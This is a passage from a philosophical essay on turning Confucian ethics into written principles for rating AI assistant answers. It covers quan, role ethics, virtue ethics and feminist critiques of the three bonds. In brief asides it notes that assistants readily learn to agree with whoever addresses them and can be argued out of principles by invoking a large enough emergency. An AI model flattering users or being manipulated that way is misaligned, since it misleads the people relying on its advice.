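Readers can check Confucius's explanation that the two men were different, which makes it better than the same claim made afterwards by any inconsistent adviser. Both men behave elsewhere much as we would expect from it. When Confucius asks four students what they would do if a ruler gave them a chance, Zi Lu answers first and says that in three years he could make a state brave, even while armies invaded it and its crops failed. Ran You asks for a small territory and leaves its rites and music to a better man. Ran You later worked for the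 rich Ji family and collected still more taxes for them, and Confucius disowned him. Mencius says that Ran You couldn't change his employer's ways.

A rule-writer could extract the rule "Encourage a hesitant user to act, and advise an impulsive one to consult people close to them first." Raters who knew whether a user was hesitant or impulsive would mostly agree on which answer followed it.

Confucius had lived with the students he advised, but an assistant often has only a few lines of text to go on. Someone who writes at midnight that he is resigning tomorrow may be rash, or may have put it off for three years. Asking him doesn't fully solve this, since rash people can think of themselves as cautious. An AI judge that compares two answers without knowing the user will either give a label near 0.5 or fall back on its own preference for caution.

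The rule also leaves out a puzzle about the reason Confucius gave. "Consult your father and elder brothers" sounds like a role duty that would apply to any student with a father and elder brothers. Either Confucius excused Ran You from a real duty, or he mentioned the family only to slow Zi Lu down. A drafter who quotes only the first answer as evidence that Confucians put elders first will have written a principle that Confucius broke a moment later. Attaching the whole story to the principle would avoid this.

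### The drowning sister-in-law

In *Mencius* 4A17, the debater Chunyu Kun asks whether ritual forbids men and women to touch hands when they pass things to each other, and Mencius says it does. Chunyu Kun then asks whether a man should use his hand to rescue his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius answers that a man who didn't would be a wolf. He explains that not touching is *li* (ritual), while rescuing her with the hand is *quan* (judgment).

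*Quan* can mean the weight on a balance or the act of weighing, a metaphor lost in Legge's translation, "a peculiar exigency". In moral contexts it means using discretion to weigh the circumstances, especially when deciding whether a norm should yield. Mencius doesn't conclude that the rule about touching is a bad one. The man may grasp his sister-in-law's arm to rescue her, but he should still not hand her a cup directly the next day. A commenter on the blog post *Is it Possible to be Too Yi 義?* distinguishes ritual as a code from ritual propriety as a virtue. The rescuer breaks the code but perhaps keeps the virtue, since he will still avoid needless indecency, such as stripping naked to swim.

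The simplest rule to extract is "Men and women do not touch hands when passing things, except to save a life." Almost everyone would apply it the same way, but, as Hart would have predicted, it doesn't cover a woman with a broken leg or a lost child. A broader rule would be "Break a rule of manners when keeping it would cause serious harm." That covers the broken leg, but judges have to decide which harms are serious. Breaking the rule of manners in such cases should also be required, not just permitted, since Mencius thinks that a man who keeps it while his sister-in-law drowns is hardly human.

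Chunyu Kun then tries to extend the exception by asking why Mencius doesn't rescue the whole kingdom, since it is drowning too. He seems to suggest that Mencius should bend his principles to gain influence with the rulers of the day. Mencius replies that a drowning kingdom must be rescued with right principles and a drowning sister-in-law with the hand, and he asks whether Chunyu Kun wants him to rescue the kingdom with his hand.

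A rule that lets norms yield whenever the stakes are high enough would support Chunyu Kun, because a kingdom matters more than one woman. Mencius may mean that right principles are the means of saving a kingdom, so abandoning them would defeat the purpose, whereas keeping one's hands to oneself does nothing to save a drowning woman. Or he may mean that some principles never yield, whatever the stakes. On the first reading he could give up a principle if doing so really would save the kingdom, and on the second he couldn't. The text doesn't settle which is right. Either way, a drafter who includes only the case of the drowning woman leaves out the limit on the exception. An assistant that has learned only the exception will be easier to talk out of its principles by describing a large enough emergency.

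The drowning woman is also weak evidence that *quan* guides anyone, because the case is easy to judge without Confucian ethics. Mencius discusses a less obvious problem elsewhere. Someone asks one of his disciples whether ritual matters more than food, and then whether it still does if a man will starve by following it. Mencius replies that gold is heavier than feathers, but a buckle's worth of gold is not heavier than a cartload of feathers. The questioner had compared a vital meal with a trivial rite. Mencius says one should also ask whether a man would twist his elder brother's arm to get the food.

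This gives a rule-writer a procedure for judging a case: naming the norms in conflict, asking how much of each is at stake, and choosing the smallest breach that resolves the conflict. The procedure rules out some bad arguments, including the one about ritual and food. It provides no common measure of what is at stake, so two careful people can follow every step and still disagree. Mencius would probably have objected to replacing it with a formula. He criticised the thinker Zimo for always holding to the middle, because someone who does so without weighing is still holding to one thing and neglecting a hundred others.

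Critics can object that the rites are not really exact, because any rite may yield when someone weighs the circumstances, and that weighing is as vague as ubuntu. This is partly right, but two Confucians who disagree about an exception still know what the rule is and which of them must justify departing from it. People who disagree about what ubuntu requires often have no such default. Confucian principles with definite defaults should therefore lead to more agreement about interpretation in ordinary cases, as long as the drafter can find defaults that still make sense. They may do no better in unusual cases.

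### When roles conflict

The daughter is also a sister and a neighbour, and Confucians offer guidance on how these roles rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics* discusses filial duty together with the doctrine of "care with distinctions", which calls for caring for everyone, but more for those who are closer. This offers an answer to the question Metz left open about local and wider harmony. A Confucian who can help either a cousin or a stranger has a reason to help the cousin first.

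The ranking of duties can be very definite. A lord told Confucius about an upright man who had testified against his father for taking a sheep. Confucius replied that among his own people fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was upright. Many modern readers dislike this verdict, but it clearly puts family loyalty above reporting a theft.

Confucian texts also give different advice about opposing a superior, depending on the relationship. Confucius says that a great minister serves his ruler according to what is right and retires when he cannot. Herr, in *Confucian Family for a Feminist Future*, explains that children may gently remonstrate with parents who do wrong, but must go on serving them with reverence even if they won't listen. Confucian advice to a bookkeeper who finds her employer falsifying the accounts would be to object and then resign. If the employer is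 her father, she should object more softly, and she would still have to serve him as his daughter after leaving the firm.

Mencius complicates the advice to remonstrate gently with parents. He says that a father should not teach his own son, because correction leads to anger and anger to estrangement, and that fathers and sons should not reprove each other to be good. He says the ancients taught one another's sons for this reason. A drafter who includes both the advice and Mencius's rule against reproof may get inconsistent verdicts. One can reasonably reconcile them by saying that a child may object to a particular wrong but shouldn't demand that a parent become a better person. The drafter has to write that interpretation down.

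A harder conflict arises when a role requires something inhumane. Ramsey (2013), in *The Role Dilemma in Early Confucianism*, asks what classical Confucians should do when the demands of *ren* conflict with those of a social role and the *li* that govern it. If *ren* takes priority, the standard comes from outside the role. Ramsey calls this externalism and argues that it turns Confucian ethics into a form of virtue ethics, because good character overrides everything else. If the role takes priority, the view is internalism, which Ramsey thinks implies relativism and condones oppressive institutions, since whatever a society builds into its roles becomes binding. He believes a third option exists but doesn't offer one.

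Mencius sides with *ren* in the drowning case, which is some evidence that he was an externalist about minor rites, but it isn't clear that he would have said the same about a son's duties. Externalism is a much safer choice for someone writing training principles. Ramsey's complaint that it may leave Confucian ethics without a claim to be a separate kind of theory is fairly mild, since this matters more to philosophers than to someone asking an assistant about her father.

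### Harmony and agreement

Confucius rejects the idea that harmony means the junior person gives way, though it can easily come to mean that when people in ranked roles have to get along. He says in *Analects* 13.23 that the exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness, while the small person does the opposite.

The *Zuo Tradition*, an early chronicle, uses soup to explain the difference between harmony and agreement. When a duke of Qi remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him, his adviser Yanzi answers that the man merely agrees. A cook makes soup by combining fish with water, vinegar, salt and plums, adding what is lacking and reducing what is excessive, and nobody would want to eat water seasoned with water. In the same way, when a ruler approves of something that is partly wrong, a good minister points out the wrong part to make the decision sound.

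Other texts support this reading. Confucius complains that his student Yan Hui is no help to him because Yan Hui delights in everything he says. The complaint may be half a joke, since Yan Hui was his favourite, but it makes sense only if students should sometimes disagree. Mencius says that urging a ruler to do difficult things shows him respect, and that a minister who dismisses him as incapable is robbing him.

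The distinction matters for AI assistants, which can easily learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan to lend his savings to a friend's failing restaurant. "Choose the more harmonious response" could favour an answer that praises his loyalty. "Choose the response that helps the user's decision by supplying what it lacks, without contempt" favours one that respects the friendship and also asks to see the restaurant's accounts. The second wording is closer to the *Zuo Tradition*, and raters could apply it more easily. But it loses the courage and tact that the minister in the story needs to correct a duke, since an assistant risks nothing by pointing out a mistake.

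### Rites, roles or virtues

Attempts to systematize Confucian ethics have produced very different results. A drafter can compare them by what each would offer someone choosing between two answers.

The oldest kind of system is the ritual code. Zhu Xi's twelfth-century *Family Rituals* gives procedures for coming-of-age ceremonies, weddings, funerals and ancestral sacrifices. Herr reports that the founders of Korea's Chosŏn dynasty (1392–1910) took Zhu Xi's handbooks as their guide to building a state. The handbooks centred on descent through the male line. Zhu Xi's followers feared that a descent group would break up when its heir died unless everybody knew who came next, which wasn't obvious because upper-class men could have several wives. In 1413 the government therefore ruled that a man could have only one legal wife. Her eldest son succeeded his father, and the sons of the other wives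 lost full membership of the lineage and had little access to power.

This rule worked as guidance because officials could use it to identify a family's heir. It was also unjust to the sons of the other wives. It could exclude them only because it was exact, since a vague instruction to honour one's ancestors would not have disqualified anyone.

At the other extreme is role ethics, which Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont developed over several decades, including in their book *Confucian Role Ethics*. They hold that a person is the sum of the roles he or she lives. In Connolly's account, Rosemont thinks that once we have listed all of someone's roles and how they connect, no separate individual self remains. Calling a woman kind therefore describes how she acts as a mother, colleague or friend, not a property inside her. *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate between Confucian Role Ethics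 and Virtue Ethics?* (Angle, Mattice and colleagues, 2023) quotes Ames as saying that the roles of father, daughter, teacher or neighbour are norms "more compelling than abstract injunctions". A follower of Ames would advise the daughter to think about what it means to be a good daughter to this particular mother, but would give her no formula, because Ames denies that the *Analects* offers one.

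Virtue ethicists, including Stephen Angle, Bryan Van Norden and May Sim, disagree, and most scholars now take their side. They think Confucius was mainly concerned with developing good character, which people then express in their roles. Their evidence, as Connolly sets it out, is that Confucius distinguishes the self from others, tells people to examine themselves, and says that an exemplary person who went to live among the barbarians would change them and not be changed. A person made up entirely of relationships would presumably change with the new company.

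Defenders of role ethics can point to Confucius's remark on good government, "Let the lord be a true lord", which also calls for ministers, fathers and sons to live up to their names. Mencius also assigns a separate norm to each of the five relationships. Word counts are inconclusive on whether this reading is right. Ann Pang-White, a contributor to the symposium by Angle and colleagues, finds *de*, usually translated as "virtue", in 31 paragraphs of the *Analects* and 24 of the *Mencius*. But the Chinese philosopher Chen Lai, whom Connolly cites, notes that the classical term for virtuous character doesn't appear in the *Analects*, the *Mencius* or the *Xunzi*, while the term for virtuous conduct appears in all three.

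Sim (2023) holds that according to virtue ethics no universal principle can capture what is right. If so, any list of training principles will misrepresent Confucian ethics to some extent. But one of Bai and colleagues' principles already appeals to a wise and friendly person, and that form suits virtue ethics quite well. A drafter could ask instead which answer a *junzi*, the exemplary person of the *Analects*, would more likely give, and attach some of the many passages that describe one. The judge would then be imitating an exemplary person, which is how Mencius thought people learned their roles. He told rulers and ministers to imitate the sage kings Yao and Shun, as a carpenter uses a compass and square.

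Role ethics has more trouble with bad roles. In his blog post *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Angle points out that the *Analects* clearly calls for people to evaluate how others live their roles, and he asks whether role ethics gives them the means to do so. He imagines a "simple role ethics" in which everyone should be like others in the same role, so that a gentle father would be a bad father in a town where fathers beat their sons.

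Ames and Rosemont reject sexist, patriarchal and racist authority outright, so they don't hold this simple view. According to the chapter *Confucian Role Ethics in the 21st Century*, Ames is committed to growth in personal relationships. They can say that the fathers in the town fail as fathers because beating a son stunts the relationship. Confucius's remark about true lords and true fathers also supports them, because it implies that someone can hold a role without living up to it.

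This reply shows that role ethicists can criticise roles, but the standard they use, growth or mutual flourishing, is not a role. Angle makes this point in *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, where he suggests that the two theories may belong to the same broader type. Ames partly accepts that roles aren't enough. In the epilogue to his book on role ethics, he says that the Confucian approach needs more abstract ideals, such as courage and justice, to decide whose claims deserve consideration, a view that is the same as, or close to, Ramsey's externalism.

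The standard of growth is also about as hard to rate as Metz's friendliness. In the discussion below an earlier post, *On Confucian Role Ethics*, Angle says that telling a flawed father to "be a better father" isn't enough, because someone has to say which of his traits should change and why. The standard that lets role ethics avoid the charge of accepting every role as it stands is therefore open to the vagueness objection.

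Pang-White combines role ethics and virtue ethics in her "role-based virtue ethics". Roles supply the context and virtues supply the limits, with broad rules of *li* and *yi* to prevent corruption and favouritism. Sarah Mattice isn't convinced that this is the best framework. She thinks roles can improve from within as societies change, and stresses that a daughter is always the daughter of a particular father. She may be right about families, but a written principle can't cover the particulars of every relationship, so Pang-White's limits are more useful to a drafter.

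Other Confucians look to institutions for those limits. Joseph Chan's *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014) defends a moderate form of perfectionism, the view that a government should help people live well instead of staying neutral about what a good life is. In Chan's version, virtues and good relationships come first, and individual rights are a fallback for when relationships break down, as the law protects spouses whose affection has ended. Angle goes further and thinks Confucians must recognise law as a separate authority that in most circumstances overrides both virtue and ritual. A rule-writer can use Angle's view directly because, unlike role ethics and virtue ethics, it ranks the norms.

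| Approach | What a drafter gets | What it would mean for the daughter | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual codes | Exact rules for each role and occasion | Her mother's care falls first to the eldest son's household | Whether the rule deserves keeping, and when it yields |
| Role ethics | Questions about a particular relationship | She should be a good daughter to this mother | What counts as a better relationship |
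| Virtue ethics | Models of good character and stories about them | She should do what a filial and humane person would do | What such a person would do |
| Chan and Angle | Rights and a priority for law | Nobody may force her to stay | What she should choose to do |

The ritual codes give the daughter the most definite answer because they assign sons and daughters their places in advance. If she is the only person in the village who can nurse her mother, she can appeal to *quan* and take on the role the codes assign to her brother. To question why the codes rank him above her, she would need a standard from outside them.

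## The feminist objection to Confucian role hierarchy

The ritual codes rank the daughter below her brother because she is a woman, and feminist critics think the ranking goes deeper than any one code. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Confucian duties attach to roles, such as ruler, minister, father, son, husband and wife.
2. Nearly all the central roles come in pairs, with one person above the other.
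3. Sex decides who holds some of these roles, and a wife always ranks below her husband.
4. A principle that is faithful to the tradition tells people to carry out the duties of their roles.
5. Therefore a faithful principle will subordinate women in the cases it covers.

In *Confucianism and Feminism in Korean Context* (2015), Heisook Kim, a philosopher in Seoul, rejects the defense that Confucian ethics rests on *ren*, or humaneness, which everyone can attain. She points out that Confucius described *ren* as mastering oneself and returning to *li*, which separates people by rank and sex. In the *Analects*, filial piety and respect for elder brothers are also the root of *ren*, so *ren* presupposes a family in which fathers and elder brothers come first. Kim thinks that if a reformer removes this family hierarchy, only the advice to love one's own family first and then extend that love to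 others remains, and modern care ethics already gives that advice.

A drafter who drops the ranked family avoids a principle that subordinates women, but may end up with one that isn't distinctively Confucian. Ubuntu's defenders faced a similar problem when judges could reach the same result from dignity. Kim probably exaggerates how much of Confucianism depends on the ranking. Serving one's parents, respecting age and using ritual to train the feelings could all survive equality between spouses, and modern attempts to revise the roles build on them. But Kim is right that a drafter cannot remove the ranking just by appealing to *ren*, because a judge would still have to decide how a humane husband treats his wife.

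### The inner and the outer

Mencius's norm for husband and wife is "distinction", which doesn't by itself imply that either ranks higher. In the *Book of Rites*, the distinction between man and woman gives rise to the rightness between husband and wife, then the affection between father and son, and then the right relation between ruler and minister. Critics can therefore say that the rules about women are not a minor part of the system.

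The distinction gets most of its content from the contrast between *nei*, the inner, and *wai*, the outer. *Nei* is the household, and *wai* is everything beyond it, including advanced learning and government office. A commentary on the *Book of Changes*, another of the classics, puts the woman's correct place in the *nei* and the man's in the *wai*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the *Book of Rites* applies this division from birth. The family hangs a bow to the left of the door for a boy and a handkerchief to the right for a girl. At seven, boys and girls stop sitting and eating on the same mat. At ten, the boy goes out to find teachers, while the girl stays at home to learn weaving, cooking, pleasant speech and compliance.

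Many Western readers take this to mean that Confucians thought little of the household. Rosenlee (2004), in *Neiwai, Civility, and Gender Distinctions*, argues that they saw it as the centre from which good government grows. In the *Mencius*, the debater Chunyu Kun credits two widows with changing the customs of a state by the way they mourned their husbands. This is a fair correction, but the boundary still kept women out of every role that did not come through their family. A woman could not become a scholar-official, minister or ruler in her own right, and it was hard for her to keep a friend outside the family if she needed a special reason to travel.

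The loss was moral as well as practical. Confucians thought that people perfect themselves by extending their good influence from the family to the state and then to the world, as Confucius did when he spent years travelling between courts. A woman confined to the *nei* could not do most of this, however good she was.

In a story from a collection of women's biographies from about 18 BCE, the minister Guan Zhong has to find out what a man named Ning Qi wants, but Ning Qi will only say "How vast, the white water". Guan Zhong puzzles over this for five days. When his concubine Jing offers to help, he tells her she wouldn't understand. She recognises the words as an allusion to an old poem and explains that Ning Qi wishes to serve the duke. The compiler praised Jing's skill, but evidently saw no contradiction between admiring her mind and leaving her a concubine when Ning Qi became a minister.

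### The threefold following

The *Book of Rites* describes women as following their fathers and elder brothers when young, their husbands when married, and their sons when widowed. It adds that a husband uses wisdom to lead. Under this doctrine, called the *threefold following*, the daughter would have little say over the job offer. If she is unmarried, the men of her family should decide whether she goes.

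Many translators call the doctrine the threefold obedience, but Rosenlee prefers "following" or "dependence", since widowed mothers often had great power over their sons. In a well-known story, Mencius was displeased with his wife because he thought she had breached propriety in their private room. His mother told him he was at fault because he had walked in without announcing himself. Thomas Taylor Meadows, a British observer in nineteenth-century China, wrote that if a mother accused her son before a magistrate, the magistrate would punish him without looking into the offence.

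Rosenlee is probably right about the translation. Seniority by generation could outweigh sex, so "men ranked above women" is too simple a description. But a widow had authority because she had raised a son in her husband's family, and she had no rank or title of her own. Nothing comparable ever put a wife above her husband. Mencius's wife won that quarrel only because her mother-in-law took her side.

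### Ban Zhao and the books for women

Ban Zhao (c. 45–117 CE) was the most accomplished woman scholar of the Han dynasty. When her brother Ban Gu died, leaving his history of the dynasty unfinished, the emperor summoned her to complete it, and she taught both palace women and male scholars. Yet in *Lessons for Women*, written in the early second century, she calls herself unworthy and "by nature unintelligent". She says she went to serve her husband's family at fourteen.

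Ban Zhao lists four qualifications for a woman: womanly virtue, words, bearing and work. None calls for unusual talent. Womanly words, in a translation quoted in Lee's *Ban Zhao*, need be "neither clever in debate nor keen in conversation". Taken alone, the list seems to support the critics' view of Confucianism.

But Ban Zhao also argued that girls should learn to read at eight and begin classical studies at fifteen, as boys did. She cited the *Book of Rites* in support, although she must have known that it prescribes the opposite. She reasoned that a wife cannot serve her husband properly without an education. Later women cited her as a precedent for their own studies. Two sisters of the Tang dynasty, Song Ruoxin and Song Ruozhao, turned down marriage, taught at court and wrote an *Analects for Women* modelled partly on her example.

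Although these careers show that Confucian women were not merely passive victims, they don't show that the roles were fair. Rosenlee (2023), in *Confucianism and the Lives of Women*, blames Western feminists of the 1970s and after for the picture of passive victims, but she also attributes Ban Zhao's career to family luck, since Ban was born to scholars who could afford to educate a daughter and her position at court came through her father and brother. A man with the same gifts had other routes to office. Ban could win girls more education only by promising that it would make them better wives.

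### How Chosŏn Korea enforced the roles

Korea's Chosŏn dynasty turned such advice into a legal and social system, which included a 1413 ruling that a man could have only one legal wife. Herr's *Confucian Family-State and Women*, which relies on the historian Martina Deuchler, describes what the system meant for women. Families taught girls from childhood that their purpose was to bear sons for their husband's line, and kept women in the inner quarters of the house. If a husband's family rejected a woman, her own family often refused to take her in, so she had to return to people who despised her. Secondary wives depended on their husband's favour and competed with the legal wife, though their sons could never have equal standing with hers. Herr writes that women who defied the system often had no way out but death.

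Kim adds that propriety worked as law in practice, and that people lost social privileges for violating it. Confucius, by contrast, thought that punishments only teach people to avoid getting caught, whereas ritual gives them a sense of shame. A defender can reasonably say that Chosŏn officials punished people whom Confucius would have tried to persuade. But the officials didn't invent the roles they enforced, and the *Book of Rites* and Ban Zhao describe a wife's duties in much the same way.

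### What critics object to

Critics who call Confucian roles hierarchical may have four different complaints in mind, and a drafter who answers one may leave the others unanswered.

Some object to hierarchy itself, but that objection would also apply to teachers' authority over pupils, and few people accept it in full. Many Confucian ranks also change over a lifetime, since a son usually becomes a father and a daughter-in-law becomes a mother-in-law.

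A more serious complaint is about hierarchy fixed by birth or sex, where nothing a person does can change her rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a husband leads because of his sex, not his ability, merit or age. Jing knew more than Guan Zhong on the one point that mattered to him, but this made no difference to her position. The sons of secondary wives in Chosŏn could make the same complaint about birth.

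A separate objection concerns unequal burdens. *Chinese women and the Family from the Confucian Perspective* (Man, 1998) retells a Han story about a woman who ran seven miles every day to fetch river water because her mother-in-law disliked well water. When a thunderstorm delayed her one day, her mother-in-law drove her out. She stayed nearby, earned her living by knitting and kept supplying the old woman with good food. The villagers praised her, and her husband received an official post because of her virtue.

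Widows also carried more of the burden than widowers. The *Book of Rites* tells a wife not to remarry after her husband's death, whereas a man could have several wives at once. Zhu Xi endorsed the earlier Confucian Cheng Yi's saying that, for a widow, starving to death is a small matter compared with losing her chastity. Removing the ranking wouldn't necessarily meet this complaint, because two spouses with equal legal rights could still divide the work of care very unequally. Kim has this inequality in mind when she writes about women who care for others until nobody, including themselves, cares for them.

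The last complaint is about *lack of exit or voice*. Exit means being able to leave a relationship, and voice means being able to object within it. Wives had some voice. In the *White Tiger Hall* discussions, which Ban Gu compiled in the Han dynasty, a wife has a duty to remonstrate with a husband who does wrong, but she may not leave him if he won't listen. He could expel her on any of seven customary grounds, including childlessness. There were three exceptions, one of which protected a wife who had completed the three years of mourning for his parents.

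These complaints apply unequally to the three relationships in the doctrine of the three bonds.

| Relationship | What puts someone in the lower role | May they object? | May they leave? | Can they reach the higher role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler and minister | Appointment, open only to men | Yes | Yes, by resigning | Rarely |
| Father and son | Birth | Yes, gently | No | Yes, by having sons |
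| Husband and wife | Sex | Yes | No | Never over a husband, though she can gain authority over sons and their wives |

A minister can leave his ruler, and a son usually becomes a father himself, but a wife can neither leave her husband nor take his position. The features that make the other two roles easier to defend therefore do not help defend hers. A principle such as "choose the response that shows more respect for a teacher's experience" keeps a hierarchy but avoids most of these problems, whereas "choose the response that encourages a wife to raise her concerns respectfully" gives her more say without changing her lower rank or letting her leave.

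### Was subordination a Han addition?

Many defenders accept most of this but attribute it to later interpretations. They argue that Confucius and Mencius taught mutual obligations, which thinkers from the Han dynasty onward turned into domination. Herr blames Dong Zhongshu and Zhu Xi. Dong connected the difference between the sexes with yin and yang, so that "distinction" came to mean that women were inferior in the order of the cosmos. Zhu then made descent through the male line the basic rule of an ideal society. Tan, in *China, feminism and the legacy of Confucius*, asks readers to separate Confucian philosophy from the patriarchal norms of its time.

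Part of this reply is well supported. No Confucian text from before the Han contains the formula of the three bonds. The closest earlier version comes from Han Fei, a member of the rival Legalist school, which relied on law and punishment. Rosenlee finds that early texts rarely connect *nei* and *wai* with gender. One of the oldest uses contrasts the affairs of the royal court with military affairs outside it. The pair doesn't occur in the *Analects*, and Mencius connects it with gender only once, rather loosely. The main exceptions among the classics are the *Book of Rites*, which scholars compiled in the early Han, and the commentary on the *Book of Changes*, which may be equally late. Herr adds that neither Confucius nor Mencius clearly claims that women have weaker minds by nature.

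But the early texts already put wives below their husbands. When a visitor praises two powerful politicians as great men, Mencius answers that they have merely behaved like wives. He recalls that a mother tells her daughter on her wedding day to be respectful and careful and not to disobey her husband, and he says compliance is the right course for wives. He assumes without argument that his visitor accepts this rule, which makes the passage better evidence of what people took for granted than a lecture on marriage would be. Herr cites the same passage in describing the submissiveness she traces to Dong's theory, but Mencius lived more than a century before Dong.

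Confucius also seems to have taken women's exclusion from office for granted. King Wu had boasted of ten capable ministers, and Confucius remarked that one was a woman, so there were really only nine. Kim argues more generally that both philosophers assumed a feudal order and wrote mainly for the noblemen and ministers who helped run it.

Critics more often quote *Analects* 17.25, which says, in the translation that Man uses, that "it is the woman and the small man that are difficult to deal with". The "small man" is Confucius's usual opposite of the exemplary person. Some modern Confucians argue that he meant only certain court ladies who kept company with such men, were insolent and complained a lot. They point out that "small man" is a special term, so the "woman" beside it may be special too. This is possible, but the sentence doesn't mention a court, and readers who didn't already want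 to excuse Confucius would probably take it as a remark about women in general. The objection doesn't need this line, because its premises are about roles, and a philosopher who admired women could still have assigned them the lower role.

So the Han and later periods probably added the slogan, the cosmic justification and, in Korea, much of the enforcement, but the ranking of husband over wife is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, yin and yang are not mainly about gender, and the goal in using them is balance, so they cannot by themselves explain why men should dominate. If that is right, a drafter could leave out everything Dong wrote about yin and yang and still rank the wife below her husband.

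Kim thinks the date matters less than defenders suppose, because people used the philosophy for centuries to justify oppression and they cannot disown that history. She contrasts this with ancient Athens, a democracy where people kept slaves but did not use democracy to justify slavery. This is a reasonable way to assign blame for the past, but it is less relevant to a drafter, who can choose which texts to use. Tan's separation of the philosophy from the norms of its time is therefore legitimate, but the drafter needs a reason other than age for classing a passage as one or the other.

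### Wang and Tu on the three bonds

Tu Weiming, one of the best-known modern Confucian thinkers, rejects the three bonds. *Between Hierarchy of Oppression and Style of Nourishment* (Wang, 2016) quotes him as calling them the "least defensible legacy of Confucian ethics" from a modern egalitarian point of view. Tu thinks they support an oppressive system that harms the weak, the young and women. Like many modern Confucians, he prefers Mencius's five relationships.

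Huaiyu Wang replies that Tu has misunderstood the doctrine, beginning with its name. The word translated as "bond" is *gang*, the main rope of a fishing net, which the fisherman pulls to open and close the mesh. Writers later used it for whoever or whatever keeps a group in order. Wang therefore translates the phrase as "three norms", because "bond" suggests shackles. Kim draws the opposite conclusion from the same image, that the son hangs from the father and the wife from the husband as lesser ropes hang from the main one. The image supports both readings, so the translation can't settle whether the doctrine is oppressive.

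Wang has better evidence in the *White Tiger Hall*, the main early explanation of the doctrine. Ban Gu expects a father to be a moral example to his sons, and a husband to support his wife according to the right way. On the wedding night the husband himself unties the ribbon in his bride's hair, which was normally a maidservant's job. Ban Gu also says that all three kinds of subordinate should remonstrate when their superior does wrong. He cites a conversation in which Zengzi takes filial piety to mean obeying one's father, and an agitated Confucius replies that a father whose son remonstrates with him will not fall into injustice. Wang concludes that the superior's authority is "provisional" and that the superior earns it by setting an example.

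This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the three bonds demanded blind obedience, but it is less convincing as a defence of the husband's authority. If virtue and ability justify authority, a wise woman married to a fool should lead the household, but Wang admits that the yin-yang theory behind the doctrine never allows a wife to take the superior position. He also argues that any organisation needs a head, which doesn't establish that the husband should be the head, and that in ancient conditions it was natural to choose the man. Even if that was true then, it gives little reason to choose him now.

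Wang also responds to Angle's *Contemporary Confucian Political Philosophy*, which defines oppression in terms of structural limits on how a group can flourish. By this definition, women who could pursue only a narrow range of virtues were oppressed even if they didn't see themselves as victims. Wang objects that everyone develops within limits, and asks how a dental practice, a class or an army could work if all its members had equal authority. He doubts that people who are content with their roles can be oppressed, and suggests that confinement to the home may have honoured women by sparing them industrial labour and dirty politics.

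The dental practice example defends hierarchy in general, which Angle does not oppose. Unlike a dentist's assistant, who can train as a dentist or find another job, a Confucian wife could not take on her husband's role or leave her own. The appeal to contentment is also weak when families trained girls in compliance from childhood, and weaker still in a state like Chosŏn that penalised women who resisted. Anyone who considers the household role an honour should be willing to let women decline it.

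Wang makes a serious point about liberal critics. He thinks Angle assumes that people need high positions to achieve high virtue, and so measures a good life by power. A farmer's wife may well be a better person than a minister. But Angle can make his criticism without borrowing a liberal measure of success, because the Confucian ideal itself describes moral growth as extending one's influence from the family to the world.

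Wang seems to be right, and Tu wrong, about how the three bonds relate to the five relationships. Both doctrines rank the husband above the wife, and Wang quotes Ban Gu and Mencius to show how close they are. But this closeness helps the critics more than it helps Wang, because if Tu is right that a husband's authority over his wife is indefensible, a drafter can't avoid the problem by quoting Mencius instead of the Han scholars.

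### The exact rules are often about women

Confucian principles look less vulnerable than Ubuntu to the vagueness objection because the tradition has definite rules. Many of the most exact rules govern women's conduct. The *Book of Rites* forbids men and women to sit together, hang their clothes on the same stand or share a towel or comb. Man quotes instructions from the *Analects for Women* to light a fire for one's parents in winter, cool them with a fan in summer and bring them soup when they are thirsty. Other manuals listed a woman's work from the rooster's first crow to the end of the day.

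Confucianism also has exact rules for men, especially about mourning, sacrifice and the privileges of rank. But few people ask an AI assistant about the privileges of rank, while many ask about their marriages. The old rules that would still apply to ordinary conversations are therefore often those that divide men from women, and a drafter who looks for clear Confucian defaults will keep finding them.

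Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has a job offer in another city and her husband doesn't want to move. Raters would agree very closely if told to "choose the response that more clearly advises her to follow her husband's lead," a criterion faithful to the threefold following. A judge told to "choose the response that better respects the duties of husband and wife," which sounds harmless and doesn't mention rank, must first decide what a wife's duties are. If the drafter hasn't written them down, a human rater will rely on their own idea of marriage, and an AI judge will rely on whatever it has learned about Confucian wives, which includes the *Book of Rites*.

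## Confucian feminist replies and revised role duties

A drafter who writes a principle about the duties of husband and wife must specify those duties. Confucian feminists have proposed several revised versions, which are easiest to compare on one traditional duty, a wife's service to her husband's parents. The *Analects for Women* tells a new daughter-in-law to care for them as she would for her own parents. Disobeying her parents-in-law was one of the seven grounds on which her husband could expel her. Lili Zhang, a contributor to the symposium by Angle and colleagues, notes that many of the classics don't say whether a man should be filial to his wife's parents.

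Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her mother-in-law has had a stroke. Her husband's family expects her to leave her job to provide the care, because they see that as a daughter-in-law's duty. Her own father is frail and lives alone. On the traditional view, she should do as they ask, and her husband has no matching duty to her father.

### Marriage as a Confucian friendship

Rosenlee would replace distinction, the norm for husband and wife, with trust, the norm for friends. Sex doesn't determine who can be a friend, and Confucian friends commit to making each other better people instead of dividing up functions. She thinks the early texts allow this because they also use *you*, the word for friend, for relatives, political allies and lovers. The model can also include same-sex couples.

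Angle's blog post *Is Confucian Feminism So Easy?* quotes Rosenlee's 2006 book, *Confucianism and Women*, as keeping a "basic hierarchical, yet complementary and reciprocal scheme" of relationships. In her scheme, people rank by ability or moral authority, and they defer to their superiors partly because this keeps the tradition going. She ranks friends this way too, although most readers treat friendship as the only equal relationship among the Confucian five. She drops rank by sex, the old comparison of husband and wife with ruler and minister, and the confinement of women to the household. Spouses divide the housework according to goals they set together.

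She doesn't want them to split it exactly in half, which she thinks many liberal feminists want. People who love each other don't usually keep score, and good friends know each other well enough to wait for a favour in return. But a friend who lets the other do everything isn't helping either of them become a better person, so she thinks the model excludes one-sided sacrifice.

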